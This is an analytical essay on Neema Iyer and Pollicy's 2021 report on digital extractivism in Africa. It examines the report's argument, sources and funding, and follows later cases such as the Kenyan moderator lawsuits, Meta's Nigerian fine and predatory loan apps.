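# Neema Iyer's critique of digital extractivism in Africa

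## Iyer, Pollicy and the idea of digital extractivism, up to 2021

Extractivism is an economic system built on exporting a place's resources, with little of the value staying there. Scholars mostly use the word for mines, oil fields and plantations. In June 2021, four researchers at Pollicy, a feminist civic technology group in Kampala, Uganda, extended it to the technology industry. (Civic technology is tools and research intended to improve how citizens and governments deal with each other.) In *Automated Imperialism, Expansionist Dreams*, Iyer, Achieng and colleagues (2021) argue that technology firms, most of them foreign, take labour, data, money and minerals out of Africa in ways that resemble colonial extraction. They call this digital extractivism.

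The first author, Neema Iyer, founded Pollicy and has explained the idea in several interviews since. She made the argument jointly with Garnett Achieng and Favour Borokini, who worked at Pollicy as researchers on data and digital rights, and Uri Ludger, who was a fellow there.

### From public health to Pollicy

Iyer grew up in Nigeria, the daughter of Tanzanian and Indian parents, and came to technology through public health, in which she earned a master's degree at Emory University in Atlanta. According to Stanford PACS's *Neema Iyer*, she then worked on large mobile-phone projects across Africa for the companies TTC Mobile and Viamo. In an interview for Digital Earth's *Break the Digital Monoculture*, she recalls moving from text messages to voice services because she had begun to doubt that text worked well and because voice left more room for local languages. In Uganda she worked under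 founders who were mostly white, male and Western. Gangji (2021), in the Forbes Africa profile *Driving Feminist Data For Change*, gives this as one reason she wanted a fresh start.

Iyer says Pollicy began in 2017, after she noticed a gap in data and digital literacy that jargon made worse by shutting most people out. Pollicy trains civil society groups and government staff to handle data, publishes research, and turns its findings into games, murals and songs. A 2019 award from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, led to an early game in which players steer an East African character through misinformation. In *Rising to the Challenge* (2021), Pollicy's annual report, Iyer counts 25 team members in seven countries.

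Iyer signed the foreword to Pollicy's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) as executive director. Irene Mwendwa, previously Pollicy's director of strategic initiatives, has since succeeded her, according to Open Government Partnership's *Irene Mwendwa*. By 2025 Iyer's title was founder and adviser. She describes herself in *Creative Technologist*, on her website, as an artist, technologist and coach living in Sydney, and as a doctoral candidate at the University of Sydney working on feminist game design.

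### Where the comparison came from

By 2021, the comparison between technology firms and colonial powers was several years old. It goes back to the work of the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who used "coloniality" to mean the hierarchies of power and knowledge that Europeans set up in their colonies and that outlasted colonial rule. Iyer and her co-authors include the term in their glossary and use it again when they find African firms handling customers' data much as foreign ones do.

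The Pollicy report also draws on Michael Kwet, who argued in 2019 that US firms' control of networks, hardware and software gives them economic, political and cultural power over the Global South, which he called "digital colonialism". The report reproduces his list of five kinds of domination, which includes charging rent, harvesting personal data, spying with intelligence agencies and shaping how people imagine the digital world. In the same year Danielle Coleman described a new "scramble for Africa", this time for user data rather than territory as in the European partition of the late nineteenth century. She saw data protection laws as a limited defence. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, in their 2020 paper on "decolonial AI", used the history and theory of colonialism to foresee whom AI systems might harm. The Pollicy report takes from them the observation that colonies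 served as test sites for new medicine and science. This observation underlies its chapter on beta testing, which it defines as trying unfinished technology on people who cannot easily refuse.

Two other well-known versions of the idea are missing from the reference list. In an abstract reposted by The Living Library, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies now appropriate social life by turning it into data, much as earlier colonisers took territory. In their view, the drive is the same, though the methods and scale have changed. They call this "data colonialism" and apply the term to all of humanity. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, wrote specifically about Africa. She argues that the AI systems spreading across the continent echo colonial exploitation, which she calls "algorithmic colonization".

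Iyer knew Birhane's paper, because she had summarised it in an essay for the Goethe-Institut, *What does the future of feminist AI look like?* The essay is undated but probably from 2020, since Iyer mentions Mozilla's 2020 awards as newly launched. She warns of a "foreign AI invasion" in which governments across Africa buy systems from foreign vendors under murky contracts, with little transparency about how the algorithms work. Her main worry is discrimination. She argues that people create and interpret data under unequal power relations, and that systems that depend on the data repeat racism, classism and patriarchy. She wants African feminists, including artists, to be involved in decisions about AI early enough to shape them. She does not discuss wages, tax or minerals. By June 2021 the focus had shifted from participation in decisions about the technology to who makes money from it.

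### The definition and the argument

Iyer and colleagues define digital extractivism as "a form of exploitation based on the virtualization or digitization of commodities and services". They add that it works through a borderless digital capitalism that continues older colonial habits of accumulating wealth. Firms may extract minerals, labour, data or even culture. In an interview with Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, *Neema Iyer*, 2022), Iyer defined it more simply as extraction that digitisation makes possible and borderless capitalism makes worse. She uses "extractivism" to mean colonial practices, so the colonial link is part of both definitions and cannot also be a finding. Cases can show whether firms extract value, how much, and at whose expense.

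The underlying argument goes like this:

1. Colonial economies exported raw materials. The authors start from South African diamonds, discovered in 1867, and the cash crops of West and Central Africa. Trade policy favoured bulk export of unprocessed goods, which held back local processing and manufacturing. Districts with neither mines nor good land became reserves of cheap labour.
2. Railways and ports served that export trade. They carried goods towards Europe and did little to connect African communities with one another.
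3. Digital networks and platforms now do the same. Foreign companies build the cables and the apps, and data and revenue flow out through them.
4. So local industry stays weak, because African countries supply the inputs and buy back the finished technology.

Iyer and her Pollicy co-authors identify nine methods of digital extractivism that firms use today: digital labour, illicit financial flows (in which they include tax avoidance), data extraction, natural resource mining, infrastructure monopolies, digital lending, funding structures (chiefly investors' preference for foreign founders), beta testing, and platform governance (a platform's rules on what may stay up). They do not consider the list complete, and suggest intellectual property law for further research. Their analysis is broader than those of their predecessors. Kwet criticised the United States, while they also cover Chinese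 network builders, a Norway-based lending group and a Ugandan motorcycle-taxi app, and they discuss policy responses to each method.

The account of colonial exports includes a causal claim backed by economic research. The authors cite Albert Hirschman, for instance, who studied when exporting a staple gives rise to other industries around it.

The argument connects colonial railways to digital platforms by analogy. Iyer and her co-authors word it carefully at first, writing that data collection over foreign-built networks "could be deemed similar" to the colonial way of building railways. Their later comparisons are less cautious and vary in strength. Colonial medical experiments and present-day trials of biometric scanners on refugees both involve testing people who are in no position to refuse. Corporate tax avoidance is also compared to the British expedition of 1897 that sacked Benin,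 carried off its treasures and killed many of its people, but the two have in common only that wealth left Africa. Coltan, the Congolese ore used in electronics, needs no analogy, since it is a raw material leaving the continent much as raw materials did before. Scholars have disputed how far the colonial analogy goes, but even a perfect analogy would not settle the last part of the argument.

Iyer and colleagues also make a causal claim. They write that part of digital extractivism lies in making the exploited party unable to create, own and use its own digital tools, and that exploitative mining leaves African countries unable to build hardware components. A year later Iyer told Stanford HAI that foreign technology companies "prevent the development of local tech ecosystems". A resemblance to colonialism is not enough to establish this. Even if a colonial railway held back local manufacturing,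 and a submarine cable resembles the railway in who built it and why, the cable might still help local firms more than it hurts them. Testing the claim would require comparing how local companies fared in countries or periods where foreign platforms held more or less of the market. Iyer and colleagues make no such comparison. They also name several things that would weaken a local industry even without foreign involvement, including scarce capital, badly run tax administration and unenforced laws. Their material on investors comes closest to describing a mechanism, because it shows how an African founder might lose out to a foreign competitor with better access to money.

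When a Western company collects data without proper consent, Iyer and her co-authors count it as data colonialism. When an African company does it, they call it an "exhibit of coloniality", though they allow that the firm may not understand the harm, or may only want to stay competitive. If both cases support the thesis, it is hard to see what would count against it. Weak law and the profit motive would explain both equally well. The harm to the customer is the same under either explanation, but the remedy may differ, because enforcing a data protection act against everyone is a different policy from limiting foreign control.

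### Sources and money

The authors did a desk review of academic papers, opinion pieces and blog posts. They say they also held in-depth interviews with "key experts", but they do not name the experts or say how many there were, and they attribute no passage to an interview. They took no measurements of their own, so each number in the report is only as reliable as its source.

The team's sources range from academic fieldwork on South African call centres to newspaper stories, consultants' brochures and an attack on a lending company by Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that profited when its targets' shares fell. Iyer told Digital Earth that the team had struggled to find sources, and that "even when we did find sources they would be from questionable companies". She said there was little else to rely on because such companies have far more money than academia.

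The report's chapter on data extraction describes a market in which companies take data "with little regard for consent and compensation", and values it at $2.14 billion, rising to $4.9 billion by 2027. These figures come from a market research firm's study. Judging by its title, which divides the market by on-premise and cloud deployment and by the size of the client enterprise, the study measures sales of software for pulling data out of files and databases. Those sales give almost no indication of how much data anyone takes from African users. Iyer's interviews also need to be read with care. She told Digital Earth that 95% of "tech for good" schemes fail, but that statistic does not appear in the report.

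Pollicy credits two funders, the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy and civil society, but gives no amounts. Iyer was also a 2021 fellow of Stanford PACS's Digital Civil Society Lab, with a project on data governance in Africa, according to Stanford CCSRE's *Neema Iyer*.

Gangji, writing just as the report appeared, describes Pollicy as a whole as "funded mostly by grants from big tech like Facebook and Mozilla". Pollicy's 2021 accounts divide income by type, not by donor, so it is unclear from them whether that was right. The 2022 accounts do list donors, and by then "mostly" was wrong. Of about 2.4 billion Ugandan shillings in income (roughly $650,000), some 280 million, or 12%, came from two Facebook companies, and Pollicy recorded it as consultancy income. Open Society, the Dutch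 development organisation Hivos and the National Endowment for Democracy in Washington each gave more, and Mozilla is not listed.

Facebook also paid, "oddly enough" as Iyer put it, for another Pollicy study of the same period, on how African feminist groups use data. Around the time of the report, Iyer was advising the company on women's safety, according to her Quartz author note. In 2025 she still sat on the Global Women's Safety Advisory Board of Meta, Facebook's parent company, according to the Internet Governance Forum's page on her. The report shows little sign of favouring Facebook in return. It names Facebook first among the companies it calls "particularly complicit", and much of the chapters on data extraction and platform governance is about Facebook's conduct.

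Iyer's own complaint about funders is that they often set the agenda for groups like hers. Most money for digital rights work in Africa comes from the Global North, she said in January 2022 on a podcast, The Good Robot's *Neema Iyer on Afrofeminist Approaches to AI Governance and Policy* (2022), and the groups have to follow it. She likened the arrangement to neocolonial structures. Her example was a call for proposals on disinformation that turned out to be about attacking China and Russia, a quarrel she thought African organisations had no time for. In the report, she and her co-authors had made much the same objection to venture capital, that foreign investors get to decide what counts as valuable in an African setting.

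## Workers, users, borrowers and refugees: the report's cases and what followed

### Digital labour

Digital labour, the first of the nine methods, works through labour arbitrage, which means hiring where wages are lower or labour law is weaker. Iyer and colleagues accept that the jobs are welcome where unemployment is high and pay better than traditional work, but they object to how the gains are split. Workers seldom ask for more because platforms tend to choose cheaper workers. Few know what their work is worth to a client building, for example, a self-driving car. African governments have also loosened labour law to attract outsourcing contracts.

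The report's pay figure is $9 a day, the rate Sama paid for data labelling in 2018. Sama is a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, and data labelling is the tagging of images and text that AI systems learn from. The report's main case study is South Africa, which overtook India in 2020 as British companies' preferred place to outsource. Companies can hire English speakers there for 40 to 50% less than at home, a figure the report takes from the consultancy Deloitte and a company blog. It has better evidence on working conditions, from research by Mohammad Amir Anwar and Mark Graham, who found close monitoring, mental and physical stress and no collective bargaining.

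A call centre is not exploitative just because it costs less in Cape Town than in Leeds, since prices and other wages are lower there too. The gap between American content moderators and those abroad is harder to explain this way. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay US moderators, who review posts that may break its rules, at least $1,000 each for mental health problems developed on the job, and more if they had post-traumatic stress disorder. Moderators abroad who had seen similar or worse material got nothing. The money came from a lawsuit, though, so the gap may partly reflect which workers could get a company into court, as moderators in Nairobi have since tried to do.

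### The moderators' lawsuits in Kenya

In February 2019, Facebook announced its first content review centre in sub-Saharan Africa, in Nairobi, with staff employed by Sama. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university science teacher who came across his friends' faces within weeks of starting. Some moderators said they watched horrific content eight hours a day for $414 a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Over 22 working days that is about $2.35 an hour, roughly twice what Sama paid for labelling in 2018. Time magazine had earlier reported pay as low as $1.50 an hour, according to MediaWell's *Meta accused of human trafficking and union busting in Kenya*.

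In the first of the two main cases, Daniel Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, accusing them of forced labour, human trafficking and union busting. Sama had fired him in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organise. The second case arose after Sama decided in January 2023 to stop moderating content and dismiss more than 180 moderators. The company said it was streamlining, and it continued to label data for Meta, according to Context's *Meta’s main content moderation partner exits in E. Africa*. The moderators say they were dismissed for speaking up. They also allege that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them, according to *Kenya*, a timeline by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Sama and Meta defend their record, and Meta adds that it is not based in Kenya and never employed the moderators.

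The moderators' biggest win came in June 2023, when a judge of Kenya's employment court found that Facebook was their true employer and called the redundancy a sham. He ordered the companies to keep paying them until the full hearing, according to Foxglove (2023), a British group that supports the moderators. The companies also had to provide psychological care (Mc Laughlin, 2023).

Other rulings have favoured the companies. The Court of Appeal lifted orders that barred Sama from making the moderators redundant, because the orders had no end date, The Standard reports. In December 2023 another employment judge, Mathews Nduma Nderi, found that Meta had not deliberately defied the order to pay wages, according to DW. Settlement talks failed. But Meta has kept losing on jurisdiction, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed its appeals in both cases, BHRRC records.

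Progress since then has been slow. Nderi postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). In April the court ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights group that monitors Africa's technology sector, was still calling for compensation and investigations, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026).

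These cases complicate the claim that African labour law is weak. Kenyan judges have been willing, at least provisionally, to hold a foreign client responsible for a contractor's staff. The moderators' problem has been delay, and Motaung had been waiting almost four years when the court postponed its ruling.

The best evidence in Sama's favour is a randomised trial of its training and jobs in Nairobi by David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Kira Wahnschafft. People randomly assigned to training and a job referral later had lower unemployment and higher earnings than a control group. The trial is good evidence that the jobs improved people's prospects, as Iyer and colleagues would probably expect, but it provides little evidence about moderation, where the main complaint is psychological damage. It also doesn't settle whether the pay was fair. Iyer and colleagues compare wages with the billions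 that clients can earn, but they do not estimate how much of that money depends on the labelling, so they give no figure for the "true value" that they want workers to negotiate for.

They also warned that companies might leave if governments protected workers better. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). It cut less than a fifth as many jobs in 2023. There is no evidence that the lawsuits drove Meta away, but one client's decision ended over a thousand jobs, which shows how little bargaining power the workers had. The labour rights group Equidem says in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* that the two companies' contracting practices make insecurity routine. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech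 in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has in effect sided with Meta.

### Platform governance

Sama's office also mattered to Facebook's users because it did most of the company's moderation for Africa. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2019 promise to hire 100 people through Sama to cover the whole continent. They treat this as a problem of platform governance. In their view, companies write their rules thousands of miles away, give African users little say in them, and enforce them badly in African languages.

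Their case is the assassination of the Ethiopian singer Hachalu Hundessa in Addis Ababa on 29 June 2020. Hate speech and calls for violence spread on social media, and 166 people died in the unrest, by the authors' count. The government shut down the internet. At the time, Facebook had not published its rules in any widely spoken Ethiopian language and had no full-time staff in the country. It also had no automated detector for hate speech in Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages, according to the introduction to Iyer's interview with Stanford HAI. Documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that employees had warned managers about the risk of violence in Ethiopia.

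These gaps were serious in a country of 112 million people, but nobody knows how many of the deaths they explain. Iyer and colleagues write that the platforms amplified the violence, but they do not measure how far the posts spread or separate killings before the shutdown from killings after it. By their figures, only 21 million Ethiopians, fewer than one in five, used the internet. This makes the size of the effect hard to estimate, though Facebook could still have contributed, since rumours travel offline and a small group can organise an attack.

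Extraction normally means taking something, so it is also not obvious why neglect should count. The authors seem to reason that Facebook profits from African users' data and attention and saves money by moderating badly, which harms those users. To show this, they would need to know what Facebook earned in Ethiopia and what decent moderation would have cost, and they give neither figure. A company might also neglect a country because it earns almost nothing there. Such neglect could still be wrong, but there would be little wealth to extract.

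Gathimba describes conduct closer to extraction. She says Facebook favoured "soft actions" over removing hateful posts because removal might have hurt its measure of "meaningful social interaction", which it had introduced to raise engagement and therefore profit. If she is right, Facebook tolerated a known danger to its users because acting on it would have cost money.

Moderation can also fail by removing too much. In June 2020 Facebook took down the accounts of 60 Tunisian bloggers and activists, and later blamed a technical error. Posts about #EndSARS, the Nigerian campaign against a police unit, were labelled false because the hashtag was confused with SARS, the disease. Stricter filters might have caught more incitement in Ethiopia, but they would probably have made more of these mistakes. Iyer has said that moderation has no clear solution. But publishing the rules in Amharic and hiring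 people who could read it would not have involved this trade-off.

A Kenyan court may eventually decide how much Facebook owes its Ethiopian users. The case concerns the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022, not the unrest after Hundessa's death. In late 2021 a viral Facebook post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front. Three weeks after the first such post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. In December 2022 his son Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, sued Meta in Nairobi. Facebook posts had falsely called Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, an agent of the Front. The three want Facebook to limit the spread of hateful posts, hire enough moderators with the right languages, and set up a $1.6 billion fund for victims, according to the legal blog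 Conflict of Laws.

Meta replied that it is not registered in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms of service require such disputes to go to American courts. The High Court refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed. The outsourcing that Iyer criticises as cheap labour therefore allowed Ethiopian victims to sue in Kenya. Almost four years on, the parties are still arguing over preliminary matters. The High Court scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026 on whether the claimants could add new evidence.

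### Digital lending

Loan apps offer small sums within minutes, without collateral. They decide who gets a loan by reading data on the applicant's phone, such as contacts, call records, location and text messages. Iyer and colleagues say that lenders profit through high interest, short repayment periods and late fees. When borrowers fall behind, some lenders also use the data to contact their friends and relatives and shame the borrowers into paying.

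The case study is Opera, a company based in Norway, whose loan apps in Kenya charged annual interest of 365 to 876%. Borrowers rarely keep such a loan for a year, but at simple interest these rates come to 1 to 2.4% a day. Someone who borrows 1,000 shillings for 15 days owes 150 to 360 shillings in interest. If they cannot repay the loan and renew it five times, they will have paid 900 to 2,160 shillings after three months and still owe the original 1,000. Many people borrow from one app to repay another. The authors cite a report that 40% of Kenyan borrowers use more than one app, and some use as many as ten.

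The interest rates come from a report by Hindenburg Research, which had bet against Opera's shares and put "70% Downside" in the report's title. Opera said that Hindenburg's report contained errors and misleading conclusions. Hindenburg's motive is a reason to check its work, though the price of a loan is easier to verify than most allegations against a company. A bigger problem is that Iyer, in her Stanford HAI interview, gave the same range for "lendtech companies" in general, when it described one company's apps.

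Independently of Hindenburg, researchers at Strathmore University in Nairobi examined seven major lending apps and found that none complied with Kenya's data protection law. Kenya has since tightened its rules. Digital lenders have needed a licence from the central bank since 2022, and they may not message a borrower's contacts to chase a debt.

Studies of how digital loans affect borrowers are more favourable than the Opera case suggests. Tavneet Suri, Prashant Bharadwaj and William Jack (2021) studied M-Shwari, a Kenyan bank loan delivered by phone. They compared people just above the credit score needed for a loan with people just below it, who should be similar in other ways. Households that qualified were about six percentage points less likely to go without something they needed after a setback such as illness. But M-Shwari charged a 7.5% fee for a one-month loan, while Opera's borrowers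 paid at least twice that rate for half the time.

Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of high-interest loans offered through an app in Nigeria. The lender approved some applicants at random, whatever their credit score. About three months later, those applicants reported higher well-being than the people it had turned down. The researchers found no significant change in income, spending or resilience, and could rule out large effects in either direction. These averages could hide a minority who ended up deep in debt, and three months is a short follow-up. Still, the trial is hard to reconcile with the report's statement that the impact of digital loans "has hardly been positive".

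### Beta testing

Iyer and colleagues trace beta testing on vulnerable people to partnerships in which governments and aid agencies that lack technical staff bring in private firms. The firms get good publicity, data and a place to run a pilot, and they seldom answer for the harm because regulation is weak. The report gives three examples, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Their main example is the registration of refugees in Ethiopia by fingerprint and iris scan. The Engine Room, a non-profit research group, found in 2019 that refugees there appeared to have no choice but to give biometric data to get help from UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency. Some thought the iris scan was a health check. These findings are good evidence that consent meant little, but much weaker evidence of beta testing, because they do not show that the scanners were unfinished or that a company used the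 refugees to improve a product. Malawi would have been a better example, since UNHCR piloted a new biometric system on refugees in a camp there in 2013.

Aid agencies defend biometrics as a way to account for where aid goes, and a scan does make it harder for one person to register twice or claim another's rations. But an error can cut someone off from food, and the data can reach the government they fled. Ethiopian law forbids sharing refugee data with outside parties, but refugees told reporters they feared it would happen anyway. In June 2021, the month the Pollicy report came out, Human Rights Watch reported that UNHCR had collected data on Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and that the Bangladeshi government had passed it to Myanmar. UNHCR said it had asked for the refugees' consent.

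The second example is lending. According to a 2020 article the report cites, some Kenyan apps lent to people without checking whether they could repay, in order to train their algorithms on who defaulted. This is plausible, since a lender with no records has few other ways to learn who will repay. It is an odd kind of extraction, however, because the lender loses money on each default. The borrower's losses come later, from late fees, harassment or a damaged credit record. The Nigerian trial, which also involved lending to people regardless of their credit score, found no large harm on average.

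The third example is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that obtained millions of Facebook users' data without their consent. Iyer and colleagues write that the company tested its algorithms on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in the United States and Britain. They call this "a clear case", but it is the weakest of the three. The company did work on elections in both African countries, but much of what the public knows about its work in Kenya comes from an executive's boasts to a supposed client, which Channel 4 News secretly filmed in 2018. Kenya's ruling party said it had hired the firm's parent company only for branding.

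The order of events does not fit well either. Cambridge Analytica worked on Kenya's 2013 and 2017 elections. It began building its Facebook-based personality models in 2014, after the first of these, and the second came after Donald Trump's election in the United States. Britain's data protection regulator reported in October 2020 that the company had taken no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries.

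## Data, networks, investment, tax and minerals: the report's cases and what followed

### Data extraction

Cambridge Analytica got its data from Facebook, which is also at the centre of the report's chapter on data extraction. Iyer and colleagues argue that Western technology companies used weak data protection laws and a lack of local competition to make their services the default way of communicating in much of Africa. The companies record who their users are, what they do and what they believe, and sell insights to advertisers and political campaigns.

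One case study is Free Basics, a Facebook app that opens a small set of websites without using up the customer's mobile data. By July 2019 it was available in 28 African countries. Facebook sets the terms on which sites can appear. The traffic passes through its servers, so users in effect get free access in exchange for letting Facebook learn what they do on other organisations' sites as well as its own.

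Whether that is a bad bargain depends on what users would have had otherwise. Facebook called the app an on-ramp to the internet. Iyer and her co-authors write that in many countries it leads most first-time users to think Facebook is the internet. Both claims depend on the app having brought many people online, and it probably didn't. In a 2016 Alliance for Affordable Internet survey of mobile users in eight countries, including Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, only about one in eight people using such free services had never been online before. The app was not always free either. In January 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that faults in Facebook's software had led operators around the world to charge users of its free services an estimated $7.8 million a month.

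The chapter also covers the privacy terms that WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, announced in January 2021. According to the report, users in the European Union could opt out of sharing data with Facebook, while Africans and Indians had to accept or leave. This is not quite right, because WhatsApp asked Europeans to accept new terms too, and the European consumer federation BEUC complained that it was pestering them to do so. The real difference was that WhatsApp said it did not share European users' data with Facebook for advertising.

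Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator opened an inquiry into the terms in May 2021 and fined Meta $220 million in July 2024. Its main findings, according to the law firm Templars' summary, *Client Alert ARCON Suit and FCCPC Order* (2024), were that Meta had taken Nigerians' data without consent, abused a dominant market position, and treated Nigerians worse than people in places with similar rules. The last finding is close to what the Pollicy report had alleged three years earlier. Meta had offered remedies in April 2024, but the regulator thought them inadequate, according to ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024).

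Meta appealed, arguing that it had no chance to respond to the calculation of the penalty and that building a consent mechanism for each piece of data would be impossible and extremely expensive, according to Nairametrics' *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 million fine* (2025). A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025 and added $35,000 for the investigation, BusinessDay reports. Meta threatened to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria and did not pay, according to Veriv Africa's *Digital Sovereignty & Data Governance in Africa*. By September 2026 it was negotiating a settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

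ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million for violating data protection* puts the number of internet subscriptions in Nigeria at 154 million in 2022, so the fine was about $1.40 per subscription. In 2024, Meta took in revenue equal to the fine about every twelve hours.

Nigeria's data protection commission settled a separate case against Meta in 2025 with court approval, according to Telecompaper's *Nigerian Data Protection Commission starts scheme to check Meta privacy safeguarding*. In June 2026 the commission launched a two-year programme, supported by Meta, to raise awareness of privacy and improve compliance, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). Meta's support is awkward for a regulator that may have to investigate the company again.

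Users who sue Meta themselves have had mixed results. In September 2026 a Lagos judge ruled that Meta had unlawfully profiled a rights group and five individuals to target advertising at them. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta argued its terms of service made the profiling a contractual necessity, but the judge disagreed. The six applicants had asked for $200 million and were awarded $100,000. Meta can still appeal. *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta* (Agbo, 2026) reports that another Nigerian court dismissed a $25 million claim that same month because the applicant had not produced enough evidence that Meta had misused her data. Iyer and colleagues had warned that outsiders can hardly scrutinise what companies collect, which is also a problem for individuals who sue alone.

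The case of SafeBoda, a Ugandan motorcycle-taxi app, raises the question of whether the extractor has to be foreign. In February 2021 Uganda's information technology authority reported that SafeBoda had passed users' data, without their consent, to CleverTap, a US company whose software helps apps keep customers. Iyer and colleagues say the authority later cleared SafeBoda of wrongdoing, which seems inconsistent with its earlier finding. They also say, without giving a source, that CleverTap sells data to advertisers despite promising not to.

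SafeBoda was also CleverTap's customer, buying analysis of its own users, so some of the value presumably stayed in Uganda. The companies' national origins were also mixed. SafeBoda had one Ugandan and two European founders and took investment from the German insurer Allianz, while CleverTap began in Mumbai.

### Infrastructure monopolies

According to the report, Huawei built half of Africa's 3G networks and 70% of its 4G networks, and ZTE, another Chinese company, built a further 20 to 30% of the 3G networks. These figures come from a 2020 article in the trade magazine CIO. Iyer repeated them to Stanford HAI, along with the prediction that Huawei would probably build all of Africa's 5G networks. The prediction was already doubtful when the report came out, because Safaricom, Kenya's largest operator, had launched its first 5G service in March 2021 with equipment from Nokia as well as Huawei.

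The operator of a network usually owns it, buys the equipment from the company that builds it, sets the prices and collects the revenue. Suppliers can still gain power, since replacing their equipment is expensive and maintaining it may give them a chance to spy. The report mentions allegations that computers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters sent data to China every night for years. Both the Union and China denied this. These are good reasons to worry about depending on one supplier. But a monopolist normally overcharges, whereas Iyer and her co-authors say that subsidies gave the Chinese companies their advantage.

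Ownership of the mobile operators is fairly spread out. Bômont and Marangio (2026), in *Africa’s Digital Edge*, a brief for the European Union's security think tank, put the South African company MTN at 23% of the African market. Vodacom, a South African subsidiary of Britain's Vodafone, has 16%, France's Orange 12% and India's Airtel 11%. These are continental averages, and one operator can dominate a single country. American companies have a much larger share of software, with Android, Windows and iOS together making up 94% of the operating system market in 2024.

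Data centres and cables have become more foreign-owned since the report. In 2022 the US company Equinix bought the Nigerian cable and data centre operator MainOne, and another US company, Digital Realty, took control of Teraco, South Africa's largest data centre company. Google owns the Equiano cable down Africa's west coast, and Meta led the group behind the 2Africa cable, though MTN is also a member. Some large owners are African, including Cassava Technologies, which was founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa and runs data centres in several countries.

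We can't judge whether a network benefits local people just from foreign involvement in it. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied the effects of undersea cables that reached African coasts around 2010. A new cable sped up the internet in places already connected to the inland network but did little for places that weren't, so they compared how employment changed in the two groups when a cable arrived. Employment rose by roughly 3 to 13% more in the connected places, depending on the data set, with little sign that the jobs had simply moved from elsewhere. Less educated workers also gained. In countries with company data, there was evidence of more new firms, higher productivity and more exports.

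This counts against the railway comparison, in which the infrastructure carries value out and holds back local business. It is less informative about platforms, because many of the cables belonged to groups of telecoms operators, some of them African, which sold capacity to whoever wanted it. A company that owns both the cable and the apps running over it might behave differently.

Zimbabwe's deal with CloudWalk, a Chinese facial recognition company, looks more like extraction than Huawei's sales do. The government would get a surveillance system, and CloudWalk would get African faces to improve its software. Iyer and colleagues compare this with Angola's exchange of natural resources for Chinese-built infrastructure. The faces would have commercial value because such software tends to make more mistakes on people who are rare in its training data. The people whose faces were used would get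 no payment and more surveillance. But Iyer and colleagues do not say whether Zimbabwe handed over any faces, or how many, so the case shows little beyond what the two sides intended. Bômont and Marangio report that Zimbabwe, along with Ghana and Zambia, has since turned down a health deal with the United States over concerns about data.

### Funding structures

Venture capitalists try to reduce risk by backing people who seem familiar. Iyer and colleagues argue that in Africa this favours foreign founders, who can raise money to copy an existing service from elsewhere and then squeeze out African competitors. As evidence, they cite a claim that white founders are "47,000% more likely" to raise money in Kenya than in America, which taken literally means 471 times as likely.

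The number comes from Roble Musse, an entrepreneur in Seattle who used company disclosures from 2018. The Pollicy report took it from a July 2020 article by Larry Madowo, The Guardian's *Silicon Valley Has Deep Pockets for African Startups*. Musse's inputs appear in Quartz's *White privilege is hurting black founders in African startups*: white founders led 70% of the Kenyan startups that had raised at least $1 million, while expatriates were 0.15% of Kenya's population. The calculation was probably this:

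70% ÷ 0.15% ≈ 467, or about 47,000%

If so, it measures how overrepresented white founders are compared with white people's share of Kenya's population, and has nothing to do with the United States. That share is itself uncertain, because The Plug's *Silicon Valley VCs are chasing Africa's startups* gives 0.15% as the share of white people, and many expatriates in Kenya are not white.

Kenya's population is also the wrong base for measuring founders' chances of getting funded, because most residents, white or black, are not seeking investment. Musse also found that 65% of expatriate founders had not lived in Kenya before starting their companies, so most of them came from outside the population he divided by. If, for example, white founders made up 40% of those seeking investment and 70% of those who got it, they would be 3.5 times as likely as other founders to succeed. If they made up only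 10% of applicants and still 70% of those funded, they would be 21 times as likely. Either would be a serious disparity, but nobody can calculate the true figure without knowing who applied.

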